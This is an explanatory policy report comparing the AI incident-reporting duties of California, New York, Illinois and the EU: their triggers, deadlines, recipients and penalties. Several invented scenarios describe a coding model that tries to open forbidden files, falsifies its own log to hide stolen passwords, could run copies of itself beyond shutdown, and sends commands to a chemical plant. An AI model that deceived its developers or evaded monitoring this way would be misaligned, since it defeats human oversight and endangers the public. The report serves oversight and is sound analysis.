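# Mandatory notification of regulators after AI risk events

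## What an automatic duty to notify is, and what it leaves to management

Automatic notification is a report that a company must send to a public authority once an event defined in law has occurred, whether or not its managers want to send it. Airlines, hospitals and makers of medical devices have long had such duties. Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have extended them to companies that develop AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats these duties as part of a broader category called adverse event reporting, in which reporting is typically mandatory for businesses and voluntary for users and the public.

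### One alarm, two arrangements

Suppose a company uses a new coding model internally before releasing it. A monitoring program tracks how often the model tries to open files that its permissions forbid. In testing, the model made about one attempt per thousand tasks, and the safety team decided to involve a human if the rate rose above three per thousand. On the night of Tuesday, March 3, the rate reaches seven per thousand.

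That count is a risk indicator, a quantity that a company monitors for signs of danger, with a limit fixed in advance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea from older industries. The company first sets a risk tolerance, the level of danger it commits not to exceed. The paper's example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Nobody can measure that chance directly, so the company picks something it can measure, such as the model's performance on a set of hacking tasks. It then works out the result at which its present safeguards would no longer keep the risk within the tolerance. Once the model reaches that limit, stronger safeguards must be in place.

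An indicator is only a proxy, though. The seven attempts may have occurred because a model was trying to bypass its controls, or because an administrator mislabeled a folder.

Someone now has to escalate the matter, which means passing it to people with more authority, from the night engineer to the head of safety, then to the chief executive and perhaps the board. If managers are free to choose, escalation ends there. Engineers investigate, lawyers advise, and someone senior decides whether to tell anyone outside the company.

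Under automatic notification, lawmakers decide in advance when a company must notify the regulator. They write a trigger, which is the legal definition of the event that creates the duty to report, and set a reporting clock, which is the time allowed for the report and when that time starts. Suppose the trigger is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, and the clock is fifteen days from discovery (a simplified version of one part of California's SB 53). If the engineers conclude that the model did this, the company must report it, even if the chief executive would rather wait until after the launch.

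The company's limit can differ from the legal trigger for notification. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a rule that would make them the same, under which a company would have to notify its board or its regulator if its estimated risk crossed a set threshold, and the regulator might hold a veto. The state laws and the EU AI Act instead require notification when certain events occur, most of them harms that have already happened. Under laws of that kind, the alarm on March 3 does not create a duty to notify by itself, but it starts an inquiry that may lead to a finding that does.

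### Why lawmakers take the choice away

The company knows far more than the state. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues for compulsory reporting because of this gap and because companies will probably be reluctant to disclose serious events themselves. The gap is widest for models that only employees use. Outsiders can learn about a released model from customer complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use produces none of these, so information gets out only when the company chooses to release it. Nobody outside the invented company could have noticed the alarm. More generally, policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems and monitor emerging risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report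 2026* (2026).

A company also has reasons to stay silent when a report matters most. A developer that has caught its model evading controls faces possible lawsuits, a delayed launch and rivals that have disclosed nothing. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and the research on them. They found that companies and individuals commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) adds concern for intellectual property, and concludes that disclosure duties should be quite specific. Arnold and Llerena observe that a company that volunteers information draws more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. A duty that binds every developer should reduce that disadvantage.

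In AGORA's copy of California SB 53 (2025), legislators give their reasons for the law, finding that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently and that authorities need prompt notice of emerging risks to public safety.

In a November 2025 indicator, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had no public framework for reporting serious incidents. Anthropic had promised to tell the US government when a model needed stronger protections than the company's second safety level, and Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information about models that posed unmitigated risks to public safety. Both pledges concerned what a model could do, and neither was a general promise to report incidents. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were already legally required to report,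 mainly about unlawful content.

The argument for compulsion is strongest when an event is grave and the company has the most to lose by admitting it, and weaker for small events and close calls. A voluntary system can collect many reports of these lesser events if reporters trust whoever receives them, and one in US aviation does. That trust is hard to reproduce elsewhere, however. Wei and Heim describe a railroad program built on the aviation model that only 23 of 800 companies joined, and they expect competition among AI developers to be an obstacle too.

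### What a report is for

Wei and Heim describe any reporting system by seven features. The policy goal comes first, since it shapes the others:

- who reports, and to whom
- whether the incidents concern safety, rights or security
- how close to actual harm an event must come
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who learns the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does next

Wei and Heim concentrate on two goals of incident reporting, learning and accountability. A system built for learning helps companies and others prevent future incidents, while one built for accountability imposes penalties or corrections after an incident. The goals call for opposite designs, because people who expect a fine don't write frank reports, so one system rarely serves both in practice. Wei and Heim also mention transparency, deterrence, legal compliance and emergency response, but they set emergency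 response aside because it needs a sharply different design.

For AI, it helps to separate four purposes of notification, because each requires something different from the invented company. Emergency response requires a call the same night to somebody who can act, though the caller can explain the causes later. For learning across companies, the report can wait a month, but it must then include the details: what the model was asked to do, which control failed, and whether another developer's model might do the same. Enforcement requires the company's name, evidence that can withstand a challenge, and a recipient with the power to penalize. Public accountability requires publication, so that voters, customers and journalists can judge for themselves.

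One document cannot easily serve all four purposes. A report written within hours contains little for other engineers to learn from, and a company's lawyers would want to keep plaintiffs from seeing a full account of what went wrong. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that existing frameworks for AI incident reports ask for different technical information, and attributes the differences to a lack of agreement about what the reports are for.

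The purpose of notification also affects what should trigger it. Wei and Heim divide the path to harm into stages. A hazard is a dangerous capability or condition in a system. It becomes a hazardous situation when the system meets an environment where it could do damage. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that caused harm. Mandatory duties generally cover severe harm events, which suits enforcement but leaves out most of the events that people could learn from. In one hospital study that they cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If the coding model tried to open the forbidden files and the permissions blocked it, that was at most a near miss. Other developers might learn a lot from it, but it would go unreported if the trigger required injury or damage.

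### Four judgments that stay inside the company

Managers who have no say over whether to report still decide whether to look for events, whether an event fits the definition, what date to treat as its discovery, and how much to tell the regulator.

Sidhu and colleagues stress that detection and triage (sorting real incidents from false alarms) come before any formal report. The invented company chose to count forbidden file requests. If it had counted something else, or set the limit at ten, nothing on March 3 would have triggered a report. Automated monitors also miss some incidents. In an analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, humans, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The number of people a company assigns to watch, and what it asks them to watch for, therefore partly determine how many reportable events it has. A legal duty to report what it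 finds may also give a company a reason to look less hard.

If the engineers do look, they still have to judge whether the model deceived anyone. It probably didn't if it asked for the files openly and the system refused, but it may have if it disguised its requests so that the log would record them as routine. To qualify under the state laws, an incident of this kind must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that often nobody can tell without more information whether an incident involved deception or pointed to a larger danger, and that incident reports are meant to produce this information.

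A vague definition also makes it easier for a reluctant company to dispute whether it must notify the regulator. Wei and Heim recount that when the US auto safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers, or denied that the problems concerned safety. One of them later issued a voluntary recall for the same problems investigators had identified. Precise wording makes such disputes harder, though it can also leave out events the drafters did not imagine.

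A duty to report within fifteen days of discovery also leaves management to judge when discovery occurred. Suppose the alarm sounds on March 3, an engineer reads the logs on March 6 and suspects something, and a review panel concludes on March 24 that the model did deceive its developer. The report is due on March 18, March 21 or April 8, depending on which event counts as discovery. A company could defend April 8 in good faith, since it had only a suspicion before March 24, but a company acting in bad faith could use the same reasoning to delay its report by scheduling the panel for May. Reporting forms do not always resolve this. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft template has separate fields for an incident's start, end and detection dates but does not formally define any of them.

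Management still decides how much detail to report. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The company may amend its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. It could write three sentences saying that a coding model had disguised requests for restricted files and that staff had withdrawn its access, or it could attach the logs, the model's instructions, and a history of earlier alarms. Either report would arguably comply. The short one would leave out most of what Arnold and Llerena think officials need to know after an incident, such as how strong the barrier was, how long the company took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before.

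Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty for severe cases, with a quick first notice and a second report of fuller findings later. This works only if the firm has findings to report, and they also cite research in which firms that feared litigation deliberately kept less documentation, which leaves less to put in the second report.

### Telling a regulator, telling the public, stopping the model

Notifying a regulator is different from informing the public. Wei and Heim reserve the word "reporting" for information that one party gives to an authority, and "disclosure" for information that goes to the public or to the people affected. According to the text of California's SB 53 in AGORA, incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will get an anonymized, aggregated summary each year starting in 2027. The invented company could therefore meet its duty in full without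 its customers learning that the model had misbehaved.

A duty to notify does not require a company to stop or fix anything. Some other rules do require a halt or a repair once a condition is met, including the "if-then commitments" that AI companies have written for themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI has committed to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" capability tier until safeguards meet the matching standard. A California Assembly committee, analyzing an earlier draft of SB 53 in 2025, called the bill's approach light-touch and observed that it set no particular standards for developers' safety plans. Under the reporting duty alone, a company can file a report and put the same model back into use that afternoon. Any response from the regulator depends on whether it reads and understands the report and has the power and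 staff to act.

### What it would mean for behavior to change

People who say that notification "changes behavior" may mean any of four things. Companies might send more reports. They might check more internally, with better monitors, fuller logs and more staff to read them. They might act more safely, for instance by tightening the model's permissions or postponing its release. Or fewer people might be harmed.

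Any of these results can occur without the others. Reports are the easiest to count but the hardest to interpret. If the invented company files two one year and eight the next, its models may have become more dangerous, its monitors better at detecting problems or its lawyers more cautious. Internal checking could increase because staff want to catch problems before they become reportable, or decrease because the company doesn't have to report problems it hasn't found. A company might also check and report more while running its models exactly as before. Sidhu and colleagues write that collecting incident information does not in itself reduce risk. Fewer harms is the result that matters most to people outside the company, but it is the hardest to demonstrate because grave events are rare and other things usually change in the same year as a new reporting law.

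Mandatory notification has a short record in AI. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it too early to assess in detail how the new legal requirements, including SB 53, would affect companies' risk management or outcomes. Most of the usable evidence comes from industries such as banking and aviation, where companies have filed mandatory reports for decades.

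## What California, New York and Illinois require

California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report the same four kinds of event, defined in nearly identical words. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The overlap is deliberate. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) described the Illinois law as building on the other two to create a national standard led by the states. The laws differ mainly in how quickly a developer must report, who receives the report, and what more the recipient can demand.

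All three laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward that total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Companies that only use or host another firm's model, or build applications on it, are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. A hospital whose licensed model injures a patient therefore does not have to report the injury under these laws. The model's developer might have to report it, but only after learning of it.

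### The event that creates the duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
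3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count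 as damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form.

The categories for tampered or stolen weights, materialized catastrophe and loss of control all apply only after harm has occurred. If thieves copy the weights of a company's best model and nobody gets hurt, the company has nothing to report. On the natural reading, it also has nothing to report if a model carries out a cyberattack by itself that costs a port operator $400 million but injures no one, because the damage is below $1 billion. A single broken wrist is enough, however, if loss of control caused it, although none of the three laws defines "loss of control."

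California's legislators narrowed the list late in the process. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the September amendments, they limited certain categories to events that actually result in harm, to address opponents' concerns. The law's whistleblower chapter keeps a slightly wider definition, which also counts stolen weights if they lead to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects but creates no duty to report.

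The state can get a warning before anyone is hurt only through the deception category, and a company has to report under it only after finding that several conditions are all met. The model must have deceived someone, so openly ignoring an instruction does not qualify. It must have deceived the developer, so lying to a customer does not qualify either. The deception must also have been intended to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, though the wording does not require the attempt to succeed.

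The behavior must also have occurred outside an evaluation meant to elicit it. Without that exception, developers would have to consider reporting the results of tests they run to see whether a model will deceive them. But the exception also keeps the state from seeing some of the best evidence, since developers look hardest for deception in those tests. The exception does not apply if a model tampers with its monitoring during an ordinary programming benchmark.

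The last condition is the hardest to judge. The company must conclude that the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of a disaster on the scale described above, but the laws do not specify the baseline risk or the evidence needed to show an increase. A company that finds one falsified log entry could reasonably treat it as a minor fault or as a sign that the model would evade control in more dangerous circumstances. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need a report to find out which is true, and their objection applies to this condition in all three states.

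### California: fifteen days, and a penalty for large developers only

Every frontier developer in California, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within fifteen days of discovering it. The civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large frontier developers. A startup with $300 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold must therefore report, but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it doesn't.

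Penalties for a large developer depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for them. That maximum is less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue. Late amendments cut it from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. To sue over an incident that the company had concealed, the attorney general would first have to learn of it, perhaps from an employee or a journalist.

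A developer must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering that a critical safety incident threatens someone with imminent death or serious injury. The authority can be a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, and need not be Cal OES. SB 53 does not provide that this emergency notice replaces the fifteen-day report, so a cautious company would submit both.

The 24-hour duty has a gap because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If thieves stole a model's weights and threatened to use the model against a city's water supply the next day, the theft would not meet the definition because it had not yet injured anyone, and SB 53 would not require the developer to notify anybody. Other laws might, and most companies would presumably call the police anyway. The duty is most useful when harm has begun and may spread, or when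 a deceptive model is about to hurt someone.

An ordinary report needs only four brief facts. Developers submit it through an online portal that is also open to the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Officials must review developers' reports, but reviewing those from the public is optional. They may pass developers' reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

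The reports stay confidential. The anonymized annual summary for the legislature and the governor covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, and leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Few companies train models of this size, so officials may have to remove much of the detail to keep readers from guessing which one had the incident.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, whether or not an incident has occurred. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. Cal OES must limit access to staff who need the information. A summary could describe a model's growing ability to evade monitoring well before the model did anything reportable. However, its usefulness depends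 on the company's own assessment, which SB 53 does not require the company to send in full.

The law partly addresses the risk that a company will avoid reporting by not looking for incidents. Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and failing to follow it carries the same maximum penalty of $1 million. A company that promised continuous monitoring and then switched it off would be in breach even if it never found an incident. However, the California Legislature let companies decide what to promise, so a developer can promise very little.

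California also bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing these risks who tell the attorney general or a federal authority that they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law. This could protect an engineer who reports a belief that managers are hiding an incident. Late amendments removed contractors from the protection. Illinois has similar protections and lets employees go directly to the agency that receives incident reports. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

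### New York: 72 hours, and an office that can ask for more

New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the earlier article and replaced it with a new one, so descriptions of the law from 2025 may be out of date.

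The new text keeps California's four categories and its 24-hour emergency duty, but shortens the ordinary deadline from fifteen days to 72 hours. The 72 hours start upon a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has.

The text does not specify whether the deadline runs from the company's determination or from its reasonable belief when the two fall on different days. Under the stricter reading, the earlier date governs, so a company cannot delay its report by postponing a formal decision once it has the facts. If a company may instead wait for its own determination, the words about reasonable belief have almost no effect, which is a good reason to prefer the stricter reading. A company's lawyers could reply that the stricter reading makes the reference to a determination nearly redundant,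 since a company seldom determines that something happened before it has reason to believe it.

A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can settle such questions. The New York State Senate bill authorizes the office to adopt rules that implement the law and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, including information from after an incident. At first, a New York report will contain the same four facts as a California one, but the office could later require a follow-up report on causes and repairs without new legislation. Cal OES has no comparable power under SB 53, which lets it make rules only to accept federal reporting rules as a substitute.

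Large developers will also fund the New York office by paying a proportional share of the cost of administering the law. SB 53 has no such charge. Large developers in New York must also file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contact people, and renew it every two years. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day.

New York also requires reports from every frontier developer but penalizes only large ones. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Individuals cannot sue under the act. The office that receives incident reports can share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2028, the office will issue an annual report of anonymized incident data and any recommended changes to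 the law.

Large developers must also send New York quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. A developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule, whereas in California it can set a reasonable one itself.

### Illinois: two recipients, and audits from 2028

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives its effective date as January 1, 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says most provisions start in 2027 and the rules on safety frameworks and audits start later. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also delays the framework and the audits, to January 1, 2028, but has no such delay for incident reporting.

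In Illinois, a developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this window matches New York's, but Illinois omits New York's alternative of counting from a determination that an incident has occurred. A developer therefore cannot argue under the Illinois law that the 72 hours begin only when its safety committee reaches a decision, though it can still argue about when the facts became sufficient.

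In Illinois, the report goes to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who can sue over a late report. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. The reporting form must also have a place to state whether the incident involved internal use, although the list of what a developer must disclose omits that item. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's and again apply only to large developers. The first annual summary is due by January 1, 2029.

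The largest difference is that Illinois requires audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent firm every year to check its compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check directly whether the company filed every report it owed. But the framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail. An auditor might therefore notice that a company had stopped monitoring, or that nobody had followed up on alarms its staff recorded. Neither California nor New York requires an outside review. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement.

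### The three duties side by side

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who must report | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | The same four |
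| Ordinary clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Ordinary recipient | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same | The same |
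| Content | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether internal use | The same; the office may require more by rule | Date, reasons, short description; the form also covers internal use |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Annual summaries begin | 2027 | 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

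### One event on three clocks

Suppose the invented company with the coding model is a large frontier developer operating in all three states, and all three laws are in force. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, April 6, 2027, a monitoring program finds that the model's log of its own actions does not match the server's record. The engineers suspect a software fault.

At 3 p.m. on Thursday, April 8, the engineers establish that the model rewrote the log to hide that it had copied a set of passwords. With those passwords it could run copies of itself on outside computers, where the company could not shut them down. Nobody was testing the model for deception at the time. They believe this shows a materially greater chance of a catastrophe. A safety committee takes up the matter the following week and determines at 10 a.m. on Friday, April 16, that it was a critical safety incident.

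In Illinois, the company has until 3 p.m. on Sunday, April 11, assuming that the engineers' findings on Thursday were enough for a reasonable belief. New York's deadline is the same on the stricter reading. If the company could wait for its committee's determination, it would have until 10 a.m. on Monday, April 19. (These times ignore any general rule that extends deadlines falling on a weekend.)

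California's deadline is Friday, April 23, if discovery means the day the engineers worked out what the model had done. The company might argue that it discovered the incident only when the committee decided, which would move the deadline to May 1. A strict official could count from the first alarm, which would make the deadline April 21.

The Illinois report is due almost five days before the committee meets. The company would have to file while it was still investigating, and could probably report little beyond the altered log and the missing passwords. All three laws allow but do not require the company to amend its report later. Regulators in Illinois and New York would therefore hear sooner than those in California, but they might learn less unless the company chose to send more or, in New York, the office had made a rule requiring it.

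The emergency duty could require the company to make its first call sooner. Suppose that at noon on Saturday, April 10, the engineers discover that one password opens a chemical plant's control system, and that the model is sending the system commands that could release toxic gas. All three laws then give the company until noon on Sunday to tell an appropriate authority. One call to the agency responsible for the plant might satisfy the emergency duty under all three, but the company would probably still have to file the ordinary reports.

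If the model had taken the passwords openly, without deception, and nobody had been hurt, the company would have had no deadline for notifying regulators in any of the three states, even though the model would have been just as able to escape.

### Whether federal law has displaced these duties

Federal action does not appear to have displaced any of the three reporting duties, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft bill that, if enacted, would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as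 those related to AI development, which seems to include all three states' rules.

The dispute was still going on in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC, a privacy organization, had contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025. EPIC argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can cancel them. This is an advocate's position, not a court ruling, and it leaves open what Congress could do.

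SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. In all three states, officials can also accept compliance with a federal rule instead of the state's if its incident reporting requirements are at least as strict as the state's or substantially equivalent to them. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, sent at the same time. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits, including audits of incident reporting, so a federal law that created only a duty to notify would not qualify.

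## What the European Union requires

The European Union's reporting requirement is in one clause of the AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets rules on AI for all member states. Article 55(1)(c), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A provider is a company that develops a model and markets it under its own name. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report the relevant information, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay," and to national authorities where appropriate. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the Act treats the two as one body. The clause sets no number of days and doesn't list what a report must contain. Most of that detail is in a voluntary code of practice.

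The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the three US states and doesn't depend on revenue, so a startup too small for the American penalties can be subject to the full European duty. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or after it learns that the model will. It may argue at the same time that the model is not among the most advanced. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2, 2027, to comply for models they had already placed on the market.

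### Which incidents are serious

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Under Article 3(49), an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it causes any of these harms, directly or indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
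- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU definition is broader than the American ones in most respects. One serious injury is enough, whether or not anyone lost control of the model. The $400 million cyberattack on a port operator, which the state laws leave out, would probably count as serious harm to property. But the EU definition has no equivalent of the states' deception category. A model that falsifies its logs to escape monitoring does not cause any of the listed harms by that act alone. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* pointed out that unintended behavior with no concrete consequence "has no obvious reporting clock." Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) also found that the law is not entirely clear about how severe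 an incident must be.

A second difficulty is that the definition covers AI systems, while Article 55 governs models. A model is the trained core, and a system is the working product built around it, with an interface, instructions and tools. If thieves copy a model's weights from a server, no AI system has malfunctioned. If a hospital's chatbot gives lethal advice, the malfunctioning system belongs to the hospital, though the model inside it came from another company. Recital 115, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident." Recitals explain a law's purpose and can't create duties alone, but a court would probably follow this one, because Article 55(1)(c) would cover very little if read literally.

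Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, they must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law. The provider must then investigate, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers only this duty. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. Article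 73 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties and had an original start date of August 2, 2026, so the Omnibus may not have formally postponed it. Either way, few reports are likely before the main duties apply.

### The deadlines in the Code of Practice

Commitment 9 of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) turns "without undue delay" into days. A company that signs the Code agrees to send an initial report within a period that depends on what its model led to, directly or indirectly:

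- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the copying out of model weights, whether by a thief or by the model itself
- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights

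The company must report even if it has only a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm. It may file later in "exceptional circumstances," which the Code does not define.

The period runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, which may be well after the incident. If a water utility's controls fail permanently on Monday and the company learns on Friday that an agent running its model was responsible, the report is due on Sunday. A company could therefore gain time by being slow to find out. The Code partly guards against this because signatories also agree to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report problems. None of the three state laws has a comparable list of sources to check.

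Suppose the invented company sells its coding model in the EU and has signed the Code. If its engineers establish on Thursday, April 8, 2027, that the model stole passwords, and the theft is a serious cybersecurity breach, the initial report is due on Tuesday, April 13. That is two days after the Illinois deadline and ten days before California's. Unlike the state deadlines, the European one would still apply if the model had taken the passwords openly and hurt nobody.

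The initial report must cover seven matters, as far as the company knows them:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- which model played a part
- what material the company has on the model's role
- what the company has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

If the company lacks some of this information, it must record the gap in the report. It sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of root causes, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguard that failed. It also adds any connected patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. For the password incident, the first update would be due by May 11. If the company resolved it on June 1, the final report would be due by July 31.

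This is close to the phased reporting that Wei and Heim suggested, and much fuller than the four brief facts that California requires. A final report would contain much of what Arnold and Llerena think officials need. However, the level of detail need only be appropriate to the incident's severity, and the company is the first to judge what is appropriate. Signatories may combine similar incidents in one set of reports if they meet the deadlines for the earliest incident. They must keep their records for at least five years.

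The AI Office can also learn of a near miss through an updated model report. Before releasing a model, signatories send the office a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation, and the Code's examples of such grounds include near misses. They then send the office the new version within five business days of approving it internally. An update could describe the coding model's blocked attempts to open forbidden files, which no incident deadline covers. But the company must first conclude that the attempts are grounds for an update, and it has a "reasonable amount of time" to write one.

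The five-day deadline for breaches may not cover every breach, because the Code adopts the Act's definitions and the Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), does not list cybersecurity breaches. If a model broke into another firm's servers and damaged nothing, its developer could argue that no serious incident had occurred and so no deadline applied. The AI Office could reasonably reply that signatories accepted a deadline specifically for breaches, which would have little effect if every breach also had to cause some other listed harm. A break-in that exposed personal data might qualify anyway, as an infringement of fundamental rights protections.

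### What signing the Code does

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. Under Article 55(2) (SpringLex, 2024), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until an official EU technical standard replaces it. A company that does not sign must still report, and it must show the Commission that its own arrangements are adequate. Signatories can demonstrate compliance more easily, but under the Code's terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

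The Code's deadlines are therefore commitments, and the legal limit remains "without undue delay." A signatory that reported a breach on the ninth day would have broken its commitment, and would have to persuade the Commission that nine days was not undue delay to avoid a finding that it had also broken the law. The same legal standard would apply to a company outside the Code, though the Commission could well measure it against the Code's deadlines. During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The Commission's FAQ gave August 2, 2026, as the date for full enforcement. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories.

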